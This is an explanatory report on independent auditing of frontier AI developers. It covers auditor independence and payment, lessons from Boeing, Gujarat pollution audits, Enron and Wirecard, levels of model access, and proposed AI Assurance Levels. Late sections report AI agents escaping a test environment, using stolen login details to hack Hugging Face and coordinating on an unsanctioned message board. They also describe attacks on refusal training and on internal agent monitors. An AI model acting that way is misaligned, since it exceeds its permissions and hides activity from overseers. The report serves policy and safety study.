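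The MAX had new flight-control software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down on the reading of a single sensor. False readings set it off in both crashes. An investigation by the US House transportation committee, published in 2020, found that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and had considered the outcome catastrophic. Some of the engineers who acted for the FAA knew of this result, but Boeing did not share it with the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of respondents in this role said they had perceived undue pressure.

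On this evidence, the failure was in reporting, because people with excellent access knew about a serious problem that the regulator never heard about. But the FAA was itself an outside checker, with legal powers that no private auditor has, and it approved the aircraft. Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. An independent audit firm working from the same documents could easily have reached the same wrong conclusion.

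So the case does not show that replacing Boeing's engineers with outsiders would have been enough. When Congress reformed the system in 2020, it kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over who acts on its behalf and introduced penalties for companies that interfere with those people. AI regulators may face a similar choice, since much of the expertise is inside the developers. If a regulator relies on company staff, those staff need a direct, protected way to report to it, and someone independent still has to test whatever could cause the worst harm.

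### Internal auditors and rival developers

An internal audit department is a less drastic way to separate checking from the work itself. Its staff are employees, but they don't build or sell the products they examine, and they normally report to the board rather than to the managers of those products. The Code of Practice recommends this structure. A large signatory can meet the relevant measure partly by making a chief audit executive, or someone similar, responsible for assuring the board that the company's risk management is adequate, supported by an internal audit team. The executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development.

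Internal auditors are there all year, so they have a better chance than external auditors of hearing about a model or training run that was left off the external auditor's list. In the ISO/IEC sense, though, they are still a first party, and a board that receives a bad report can keep it private. External financial auditors may use internal auditors' work, but they first judge how competent and objective those auditors are, and they remain responsible for the audit opinion. AI auditors could sensibly do the same where the developer has an internal audit team. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared developers' risk governance and found that some safety frameworks mentioned neither internal nor external audit.

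Another halfway arrangement is for developers to test each other. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, Anthropic's Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's own reasoning models answered more of them and made more errors. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, cooperated more readily than the others with simulated misuse, such as requests for help with weapons or drugs.

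A rival developer has skills that few audit firms can match, and no wish to protect the company it is testing. When two developers tested each other's models, they produced useful comparisons that neither could have made by testing only its own. But the exchange was not an audit, because the companies did not agree on criteria or give an opinion on whether a model met them, and each tested finished models from outside without examining how the other company worked. Each also had a commercial interest in how the other's results looked, and a reason to be lenient if it expected to be tested in return. The Code's definition of an independent evaluator deals mainly with whether the evaluator depends on the developer or is controlled by it, so it mostly doesn't address rivalry. It does mention conflict-of-interest policies, and a competitor would need a strong one.

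### Complement or replacement

The Frontier Model Forum holds that outside assessments "can complement – but do not replace" internal safety work. Its main reason is that internal teams understand their systems and how they built them, while outsiders bring different methods, specialised expertise and a fresh view. The Forum also notes that few organisations can yet do this work rigorously and securely. Repeating a developer's tests in full takes a lot of time and computing power, and may expose trade secrets. The Forum therefore wants developers to bring in assessors at the times and to the depth most likely to be informative. That might mean a light check for a model far from any dangerous threshold and a fuller one for a model close to it.

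This is a good argument for keeping internal teams, but a weaker one for letting the developer decide when outsiders come in. A company that has underestimated a model's abilities will also think the model needs only a light check. One of the three functions the Forum describes for outside assessors is to supply extra staff or expertise for the developer's own testing, which remains a first-party check rather than an independent one.

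Critics of self-assessment often say that companies should not grade their own homework. The pollution studies give this some support, since companies' own reports were least informative where performance was worst. Frontier developers also compete to release models quickly, and a team that reports a serious fault may delay a lucrative launch.

Critics of self-assessment object that the company running the tests also decides what counts as a pass and vouches for the result. Few of them propose abolishing internal testing, and its defenders can give fair reasons to keep it. An outside grader who understands the work less well may grade less accurately, and hired auditors also have a conflict of interest, because the audited company pays them. Some faults also need fixing during training, long before an outsider arrives.

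The two sides disagree less about the testing itself than the slogan suggests. In the Forum's account of replication, assessors concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold, instead of repeating everything. Under that approach, a developer could run most of the tests itself, much as the CV vendor calculated its own selection rates. The auditor would need the right to choose which results to repeat, to add its own tests and to publish an opinion that the developer cannot change.

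## Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor with the right to choose the tests and publish its opinion may still have a reason to be lenient with the developer. In most industries, the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor.

Accountants distinguish between independence in fact and independence in appearance. Auditors are independent in fact if no interest or pressure affects their judgement, and in appearance if a well-informed outsider would have no reason to suspect such influence. An auditor who owns shares in the client may still give an honest opinion, but readers cannot tell whether it is honest. Another auditor with no visible ties may be hoping for a job at the client. Since nobody can inspect an auditor's motives, rules on shareholdings, fees and job moves mostly deal with appearance.

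### How a client can bend a finding

The choice of auditor can bias the result even if every auditor is honest. Suppose half the auditors in the market would fail the CV tool because few women reach the first page, and the other half would pass it because it marks enough women as "suitable". A vendor that sounds out three auditors before hiring one has an 87.5% chance of finding at least one who would pass the tool (1 − 0.5³ = 0.875). Auditors can see which competitors get hired, so over time a reputation for leniency becomes valuable.

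Once the vendor has hired an auditor, the hope of repeat business matters too. For an auditor who has found a fault and thinks only of money, hiding it pays when

r × V > q × S

Suppose an auditor expects $1 million in future profit from a client, and reporting a fault would make the client 50 percentage points more likely to leave. Reporting the fault then costs the auditor $500,000 on average. If a hidden fault has a 5% chance of coming to light, and the auditor would lose $5 million if it did, hiding the fault costs $250,000 on average.

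Consulting work makes V larger. A firm that earns $200,000 a year from auditing a client and $800,000 from advising it has five times as much to lose as a firm that only does the audit. An auditor that also consults may have to judge its own advice, for instance if it helped design the safeguards it later examines.

Few auditors would make this calculation deliberately. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Bazerman and co-authors, who argue that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. If they are right, appeals to professional ethics won't help much, so it matters whether changing the incentives does.

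### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the back-checks described earlier were part of a randomised experiment. Since 1996 the state has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and send a report to the plant and the regulator. The rules looked strict, since audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

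But the plants chose and paid the auditors, and before the study began the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

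Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a reformed system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. Each plant in the reformed system had to use an auditor the researchers assigned at random, who was paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

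Near the end of the second year, the colleges back-checked plants in both groups, so the two groups could be compared directly. The percentages in the first two rows below are approximate and derived from the study's regression estimates.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
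| Readings falsely reported as within the limit (the difference) | 29 points | 5 points |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |

The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old system, auditors reported 7% of particulate readings as over the limit, while back-checks found 59% over it. The auditors seem to have cheated by reporting readings just under the limit. They put nearly three-quarters of plants between 75% and 100% of it, which was low enough to comply but not so low as to look suspicious. This practice became much less common under the reforms but did not disappear.

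Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 15 of the 34 in the second year. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at reformed plants than at the others. This is a problem for any scheme that relies only on selecting trustworthy firms, because the same firms' honesty varied with who had hired them and whether anyone might check.

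Pollution fell too, though the evidence is weaker. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants with reformed audits than at comparison plants. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate also depends partly on a few very dirty comparison plants. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

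The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the worst polluters made most of the cuts in pollution. They had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's electricity over 70% of the time when readings were more than ten times the limit, but under 10% of the time when they were less than one and a half times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a bundle, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. They had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. In the inequality above, random assignment brings r close to zero, back-checks raise q, and a better fee raises S because an auditor has more to lose by being struck off. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still skip the measurements or accept a bribe. If plants still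 chose their auditors, a lenient auditor could expect to be hired again. Reported pollution at reformed plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, which hints that the pay mattered. But every reformed plant moved to the new pay at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump.

A government that copied only the central pool could not expect an 80% reduction. The experiment also did not test a levy on the audited companies, because the researchers raised the money for the pool themselves. The experiment lasted two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. They tentatively estimate that the reforms cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300.

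### Factory audits for global brands

Many multinational companies hire auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 such audits, all by one large auditing firm, at nearly 6,000 suppliers. It compared audits of the same supplier over time, so lasting differences between suppliers could not explain the results.

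Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid than when the buyer did, a difference of about half a violation given the average of 6.5 per audit. They reported 4% fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before. Returning auditors may be friendly with the managers or look mainly for the problems found last time.

An 8% difference is small compared with the effect in Gujarat. One possible reason is that the factories rarely controlled the arrangement. Buyers nearly always decided who would pay, and a global audit firm with many corporate clients has more to lose than a small local one. If that explains the gap, letting a company choose its auditor does more damage than letting it pay. The studies measure different things, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

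The auditors' characteristics mattered about as much as who paid them. All-female teams reported 6% more violations than all-male teams, and mixed teams reported 7% more. Seven extra training courses were associated with roughly one more reported violation. More experienced teams also reported more, but each added year made less difference. Short and colleagues could count only the violations that auditors recorded, so a higher count might reflect better detection, more willingness to report, or a stricter reading of the rules. Even so, a company that wants strict scrutiny has reason to consider who is on the audit team as well as who pays.

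### Enron and Wirecard

Enron, a US energy company, collapsed in 2001 after years of misleading accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also sold it a great deal of advice. Whether that work had compromised the auditor's independence was among the important questions for Congress listed by the Congressional Research Service (2002). Internal documents obtained by House investigators and described by Fox News (2015) show that Andersen staff assessed Enron as a client in February 2001. They discussed the conflicts of interest of Enron's chief financial officer, who was earning money from a partnership that did business with the company. They also estimated that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year. Andersen kept Enron as a client after the staff judged that they could manage the risks.

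A client as large as Enron can determine the career of the partner and the fortunes of the local office running its audit. Andersen as a whole depended on Enron far less. Its worldwide revenue was about $9 billion, so even $100 million from Enron would have been little more than 1% of it.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which bars audit firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and requires a committee of the client's board, rather than its managers, to choose the auditor. The lead audit partner must leave the audit after five years. The Act also bars a firm from auditing a company whose chief executive or chief financial officer worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year. Three former chairmen of the US securities regulator also wanted companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not agree. The client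 still pays the auditor, and Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

The German payments company Wirecard, worth €24 billion at its peak in 2018, illustrates another form of dependence. The Irish Times' *German watchdog finds EY’s Wirecard audits grossly negligent* (2024) reports that Wirecard became insolvent in June 2020 after disclosing that half its revenue and most of its profits did not exist. EY, one of the four largest accounting firms, had given it clean audit opinions for nearly a decade.

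The German parliament appointed a special investigator, Martin Wambach, whose team went through EY's working papers and 40,000 emails. According to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report*, Wambach found that EY had missed signs of fraud and relied on executives' verbal assurances on key questions. BNN Bloomberg's *EY’s Wirecard audits faulted by German parliament investigator* cites a person familiar with the findings as saying that EY's evidence came from Wirecard's own statements rather than from neutral parties such as banks.

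These findings concern the evidence auditors rely on rather than how they are paid. Even if a regulator had assigned EY to Wirecard by lottery and paid it from a central pool, an audit that relied on the client's word would still have failed. The CV vendor's doctored file raises the same problem on a smaller scale.

The penalties were modest for a fraud of this size. Germany's Auditor Oversight Body (2023) fined EY €500,000 and banned it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest clients, a category that includes listed companies. It also fined five auditors between €23,000 and €300,000, and seven others avoided a decision by giving up their licences. The ban probably hurt EY more than the fine, since the firm lost significant market share among Germany's largest companies.

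Civil claims could still raise the cost. In October 2026 Germany's highest civil court ruled that a model case brought for investors against EY was inadmissible, and *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026) reports that the investors' lawyers want to resume the suspended individual lawsuits. In the criminal trial over the alleged fraud, a Munich court is due to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, according to the news agency report *WDH/Wirecard* (2026).

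### Auditing an industry with very few clients

Rules for financial auditors commonly treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides more than 10 to 15% of the audit firm's income. A firm that specialized in frontier AI would struggle to stay below that. If one firm audited all six companies that made the White House pledge, for equal fees and with no other income, each client would provide 16.7% of its income. If two firms each audited three of the companies on the same terms, each client would provide 33%.

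An auditor can meet the limit by earning money elsewhere. For a $2 million audit, it would need a total income of at least $20 million under a 10% limit, or about $13.3 million under a 15% limit. A large accounting firm could manage this easily, but the small organisations with the most relevant experience would struggle. Brundage and colleagues put the staff of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, at roughly 21 to 50, and that of Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for deception, at 15 to 20. A strict fee limit would therefore favour firms that know less about AI. It would not necessarily make them independent, as Andersen comfortably met such a limit. A better rule might also count how much of a partner's or a team's work comes from one developer.

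Individual auditors can also have a conflict of interest through the shares they own. Many of the people best able to audit a frontier developer used to work for one, and these companies pay staff partly in shares. Someone with $2 million in a developer's shares would lose $100,000 if a critical report lowered their value by 5%. Someone with shares in a rival might be tempted to be too harsh. Financial audit rules generally forbid the people on an audit to own any shares in the client. Copying this rule would exclude many qualified people, and shares in a private company can be difficult to sell. A workable compromise would be to keep shareholders off audits of the developer they own shares in and its direct rivals, but let them help with methods or training. Even this would make auditors harder to find, because the field is so small.

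Brundage and colleagues call for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms to stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor, and cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors. Cooling-off periods address conflicts of interest that rules on fees don't cover. However the audit is funded, an auditor who hopes to join the developer next year has a reason to please it, and one who left it last year may be judging their own work or that of former colleagues. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluators of AI, also sets conditions for independence.

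Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. Barring everyone who leaves a developer from auditing for two years would worsen the shortage. Barring them only from auditing their former employer would reduce the supply of auditors much less and still remove most of the conflict of interest.

An auditor who takes no money from a developer may still depend on that developer for access to future models. Brundage and colleagues see this dependence as a source of pressure to soften conclusions.

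### Other ways to choose and pay

Charitable grants and payments from developers currently fund AI assessment organisations. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to their revenue, and the fund would pay the auditors. No auditor's fee would then depend on pleasing one company. But if an industry body runs the fund, its members may all prefer lenient audits, and the chemical industry's experience with Responsible Care is discouraging. A common fund also doesn't stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor if each can still pick its own. And because a flat fee is the same for careful and careless work, somebody has to check the results, as the back-checkers did in Gujarat.

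If a regulator assigns auditors, developers can't shop for a lenient one. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared auditing regimes in nine high-risk industry settings and suggested that a public body appoint auditors from a pool according to their expertise. It also noted that the most independent auditors may be less efficient and less flexible than private ones. A new auditor could spend months learning how a developer works, and Duflo and colleagues accept that assignments in complex settings should last longer than a year. There are also few qualified firms to choose from, and conflicts of interest could rule some out. Regulators would also need a law that lets them assign auditors, and the White House pledge leaves companies to hire their own.

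Insurers could be the clients instead. An insurer that covers a developer's liabilities loses money if it underestimates the risk, so it should want an accurate audit. Brundage and colleagues find this attractive, though two of them work for the AI Underwriting Company, which is in the AI insurance business. However, an insurer cares about its own losses, and policies have limits. A fault with a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm has an expected harm of $100 million, but an insurer whose policy pays at most $100 million expects to lose only $1 million. It therefore has little reason to spend heavily on finding the fault. Insurers also compete for developers' business, and one that demanded unusually tough audits might lose customers.

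Business customers in sensitive fields such as health care could also pay, much as brands pay for factory audits. In the supply-chain evidence, auditors reported more violations when the buyer paid, which gives this idea some support. But because all customers benefit from an audit, each would prefer that another paid for it.

An auditor paid with public money has no commercial client. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical model tests and that private auditors do more of the work on governance and security. They recommend paying for this with a mix of public budgets and industry fees, and estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff. Their case studies describe who audits each industry but don't measure how well the audits work. Government funding can also put pressure on auditors. A ministry that wants its country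 to lead in AI may not welcome a damaging report about a national champion, and budgets can shrink after an election.

Charitable funding is quicker to arrange and avoids government influence, but it is unlikely to pay for regular audits of a whole industry. Donors can also have conflicts of interest. Jaan Tallinn, a prominent funder of AI safety work, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Other donors have strong opinions about how dangerous AI is, and an auditor that depends on their money may find it awkward to report that a system is safe.

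Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any of these models, because there is so little evidence comparing them. Assignment combined with back-checks has the best support, though that evidence comes from pollution audits in one Indian state. Industry could fund it if developers control neither the choice of auditor nor the size of the fee. Even without a law, a developer could sign a multi-year contract that doesn't let it cancel over a finding, publish the fee, and let a second auditor repeat part of the work. A supervisor for auditors could later take over the checking.

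## What the auditor is allowed to see

An auditor that is independent of the developer can still miss a fault that its access doesn't reveal. The developer usually decides how much access to give, and Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators of frontier models had no more access than an ordinary customer.

### Black, grey and white boxes

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) classifies access by how much of a system the auditor can see. With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. With white-box access, the auditor can see the whole model, including its weights, its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) and its gradients, which show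 how a small change to the input would alter the result. The auditor can also fine-tune the model (train it further).

An auditor with "outside-the-box" access also gets information about how the company built and uses the system, including training data, source code and internal test results. An auditor may have all the model's weights and still know none of this. If the CV tool ran on a language model, each kind of access would help the auditor find different faults.

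| Access | What an auditor of the CV tool could do | A fault it could reveal | A fault it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex | Different scores within a pair | A bias that appears only with wording nobody tried |
| Grey-box | Also see the probabilities behind each score | Small differences that rounding hides | The cause of those differences |
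| White-box | Also search the model's internals and fine-tune it | Unusual wording that triggers the bias | A test that the vendor chose to skip |
| Outside-the-box | Read the training data, code and internal test results | Training data from an employer that favoured men | A new CV that the finished model scores unfairly |

The main weakness of black-box testing is that an auditor can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs. If a fault appears on one input in a million, an auditor who tries 10,000 random inputs has about a 1% chance of seeing it, while a service that handles a million requests a day would produce it about once a day. An auditor who finds no faults this way therefore cannot prove, without further assumptions, that the system has none.

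Gradients make the search far less random because they show which changes to an input push the model towards failure. The resulting inputs are often gibberish that a human tester would be very unlikely to try. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running such a search on an open model and then trying the results on the closed ones.

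Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo almost all of that training. An auditor who can fine-tune the model can therefore measure what a thief could do with stolen weights, whereas black-box access shows only the refusals. An auditor with only black-box access may also be unable to tell whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it, which matters if the filter later changes.

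White-box access might even provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A black-box auditor can only compare the model's answers to conservative and liberal users, while a white-box auditor can train a classifier to guess the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics, though the classifier might just be a poor one. Casper and colleagues accept that such methods are imperfect and that nobody has yet scaled a thorough analysis to large models.

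The case for deeper access has other limits. Human testers with only black-box access still produce some of the best attacks on language models by writing prompts by hand. Three of the paper's many authors worked at Apollo Research, which would benefit from deeper access. Cen and Alur defend black-box testing as the necessary minimum because it examines how the actual system behaves, including on inputs that have not yet come up in use. It also carries less risk of leaks. The two papers are compatible, because a black-box audit can support a narrow claim, such as that the tool scored 5,000 pairs of CVs equally, but is weak evidence that a frontier model has no dangerous abilities.

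Readers therefore need to know what access an auditor had. Casper and colleagues want audit reports to disclose it, because auditors can report finding no problems after very different amounts of scrutiny.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that depend on the auditor's access, time and methods. The last column gives their forecasts from January 2026.

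| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a system; a few internal documents | Tests for dangerous capabilities; some red-teaming; interviews with key staff | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of logs and training data; safety documents; staff from several departments | Repeating some internal tests; extensive red-teaming; comparing practice with policy | Early to mid-2026 |
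| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; any decision or process | Continuous monitoring; study of model internals; review of major decisions as they happen | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs and physical facilities | Unannounced inspections; several independent teams; checks for altered hardware | Possibly late 2027 |

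The forecasts for the top two levels assumed that large investments would begin soon. The access labels are also imprecise. AAL-1 includes the model's written reasoning and the raw scores behind its word choices, which Casper and colleagues would count as grey-box information.

At AAL-1, the auditor largely takes the company's word. It can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, or an obvious gap between a policy and the documents. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it has gathered itself, so it can also catch sloppy work and a company that reports only its favourable test results. But it assumes that the parts it sampled resemble the rest, and that the company isn't trying to deceive it.

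An AAL-3 audit should expose most concealment, including large training runs that the company didn't disclose. It could still fail if someone had compromised the monitoring equipment, and it depends on at least one auditor being honest and competent. AAL-4 is for cases where the company might take every opportunity to cheat, and Brundage and colleagues compare it to verifying arms control treaties. Even AAL-4 would not rule out a completely new method of evasion.

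They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Neither level would reliably expose a developer that set out to deceive its auditor. The levels describe the work that goes into an audit, not a measured detection rate, so two AAL-2 audits could differ greatly in how many faults they find.

### Whether AAL-2 arrived on time

The forecast of early to mid-2026 for AAL-2 depended on investment in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. By mid-2026, auditors had some of the necessary access. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an assessment in which METR used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information such as how the companies used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small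 "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

In March 2026 METR also published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. Separately, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

All this goes well beyond testing a public chatbot. But in the sabotage review METR critiqued a case Anthropic had written, which is a narrower task than building an independent one, and the three-week exercise covered only part of Anthropic's monitoring. An AAL-2 audit would also repeat a sample of the company's tests, interview staff in several departments and confirm that the audited model is the one in use. As of early December 2026, no published audit labelled AAL-2 seems to exist. That is weak evidence that none has been done, because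 a company may have commissioned one privately or an auditor may have done similar work under another name. The forecast probably came true for some of the access but not for the complete audit.

The White House pledge is unlikely to change the situation quickly. It commits each company to hire an external auditor by 31 December, but Stan reports that the companies have until 31 January 2027 to put in place minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls. So an auditor might start before the company has written some of the standards it will be audited against. Since an AAL-2 audit takes months, one that began in January would be unlikely to finish before spring.

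### Right about a part, wrong about the company

Giving an auditor more access to one system doesn't prevent the four abstraction errors described earlier, which come from judging a whole company by one part. Avoiding each error requires different evidence.

The system an auditor examines may not represent the developer's other systems. Besides its main product, a developer may have research models, previews for partners, versions adapted for single customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public gets. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped their test environment and used stolen login details to hack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). A flawless audit of ChatGPT as customers use it might never have covered that test environment. An auditor could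 look for missing systems by comparing the company's list with records of computing use, since a large amount of unexplained computing might point to a model that isn't on the list.

The deployed system may also be configured differently from the one the auditor tested, even if the model's weights are identical. Developers can change the standing instructions, the filters, the tools the model can use, or the rules that decide which model answers a request. Some changes apply only to certain users or at certain times of day. The auditor therefore needs to see the settings in use. AAL-2 also includes developing a statistical "signature" of the model's behaviour to check whether customers are getting the audited model.

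An auditor has to test the assembled system under realistic conditions, as well as its parts, because parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had coordinated over several days on a shared message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. Testing one agent alone would not have shown how a group of them might cooperate. Testing only the parts can also make a company look worse than it is, because strong controls may keep a model with worrying abilities fairly safe.

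A developer may secure its products well but protect its training computers and stored model weights poorly. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have taken research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier developers. Penetration testers, who look for security holes by attacking a system with permission, could examine these internal systems. If a separate firm does this work, the lead auditor still needs its findings.

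Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the models and systems, the computing hardware, and how the company makes decisions. Interviews and records of past decisions help an auditor judge how far to trust the other evidence. If staff describe a habit of rushing safety checks, for example, the auditor has a reason to repeat more of the company's tests.

### Why findings expire

Even a sound conclusion about the whole company has a limited life. Suppose a developer changes a system every week and each change has a 5% chance of making an audit's conclusion wrong. The chance that at least one such change has happened after n weeks is

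1 − 0.95ⁿ

After 13 weeks it is about 49%, and after 26 weeks about 74%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a problem for AAL-2. If testing takes three months, the earliest results could be out of date by the time the report appears.

Brundage and colleagues propose checking each part of a company as often as it tends to change. Repeating the entire audit every week would be impractical, and most of a company doesn't change that fast. Examining a company's safety culture and how it approves releases once or twice a year may be enough. A new training run, release or serious incident would trigger its own review. Software would continuously monitor the fastest-changing parts, such as filter settings and the behaviour of the public service, and alert the auditor when they moved outside the conditions of the audit.

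Under "live certification", a certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. It would also set a threshold for which changes matter. The developer would warn the auditor of planned changes, and a change that crossed the threshold would suspend or downgrade the certificate until the auditor had reviewed it. A simpler version would give the certificate an expiry date. Information security and aviation rules already require organisations to keep meeting a certificate's conditions after receiving it.

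The hard part is deciding how large a change must be to suspend the certificate. Financial auditors have rules of thumb about how large an error must be to matter, but AI auditors have no agreed equivalent. If every small update suspended the certificate, customers would soon ignore the warnings, but a threshold set too high would let dangerous changes through.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose an audit found that a filter missed 2% of harmful requests, and the rules require a review only when an update raises that rate by more than one percentage point. Six updates that each add 0.8 points would bring the miss rate to 6.8% without triggering a review. The monitoring software should therefore compare each new version with the one the auditor examined, as well as with the version before it.

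### Developers' reasons for limiting access

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit what auditors see. Model weights and training methods are valuable trade secrets, and leaked weights could also give criminals a capable model without safeguards. An auditor that works for several rivals might carry ideas from one to another. Privacy law can restrict who sees training data, and export controls can restrict what foreign nationals see.

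Some of the objections are less convincing. While lobbying on the draft AI Act in 2021, Google said there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. They also point out that developers already trust employees with the secrets that auditors would see, and that employees may be more likely than auditors to take know-how to a competitor, because developers regularly recruit from each other.

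Cost is another reason. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. Frontier developers can afford these sums, so they probably worry more about staff time and the risk of delaying a release. Automated tests and reusable secure facilities could reduce the cost of later audits.

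Several technical arrangements let auditors study a model without taking a copy away. A developer can run the auditor's analysis on its own servers and return only the results. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. It needs careful design, because some results reveal the weights indirectly. In one layer of a model, the basic calculation is

y = Wx

where x is the layer's input, W its table of weights and y the result. An auditor who sees x and y for enough different inputs can solve for W. The developer might therefore refuse some requests, and someone has to decide whether each refusal is reasonable.

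Auditors can also write their tests on a mock version of the model and send them to the developer to run on the real one. Or they can work in a secure room at the developer's offices, much as nuclear inspectors work on site. The room costs more than a remote connection but gives the auditor more freedom.

Both the developer and the auditor need to keep material secret, since a developer that sees the auditor's questions could train its next model on them. Secure hardware might protect both sides by running the tests where neither can see the other's material. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software called PySyft, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

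A contract can require auditors to keep information confidential and make them liable for leaks. It can also bar the developer from training its models on the auditor's tests, and name a mediator for disputes about access. An audit firm can divide the work so that few people see the most sensitive material. In February 2026, METR published an outline of how it protects confidential information.

These measures make access safer, but they don't give a developer a reason to grant it. Casper and colleagues expect developers to limit access unless the law requires it. Brundage and colleagues propose a partial remedy borrowed from financial auditing: if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it instead of treating the missing evidence as neutral. This would work only if the auditor could publish the refusal and customers or regulators cared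 about it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also depend on what employees feel able to tell them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had brought in METR to examine that incident, and two METR staff members and a contractor from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published their findings on 26 August.

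OpenAI said in a statement that a thorough investigation had found the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News reports that OpenAI denied the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details of what the researchers had done. The company also said its work required a high degree of trust.

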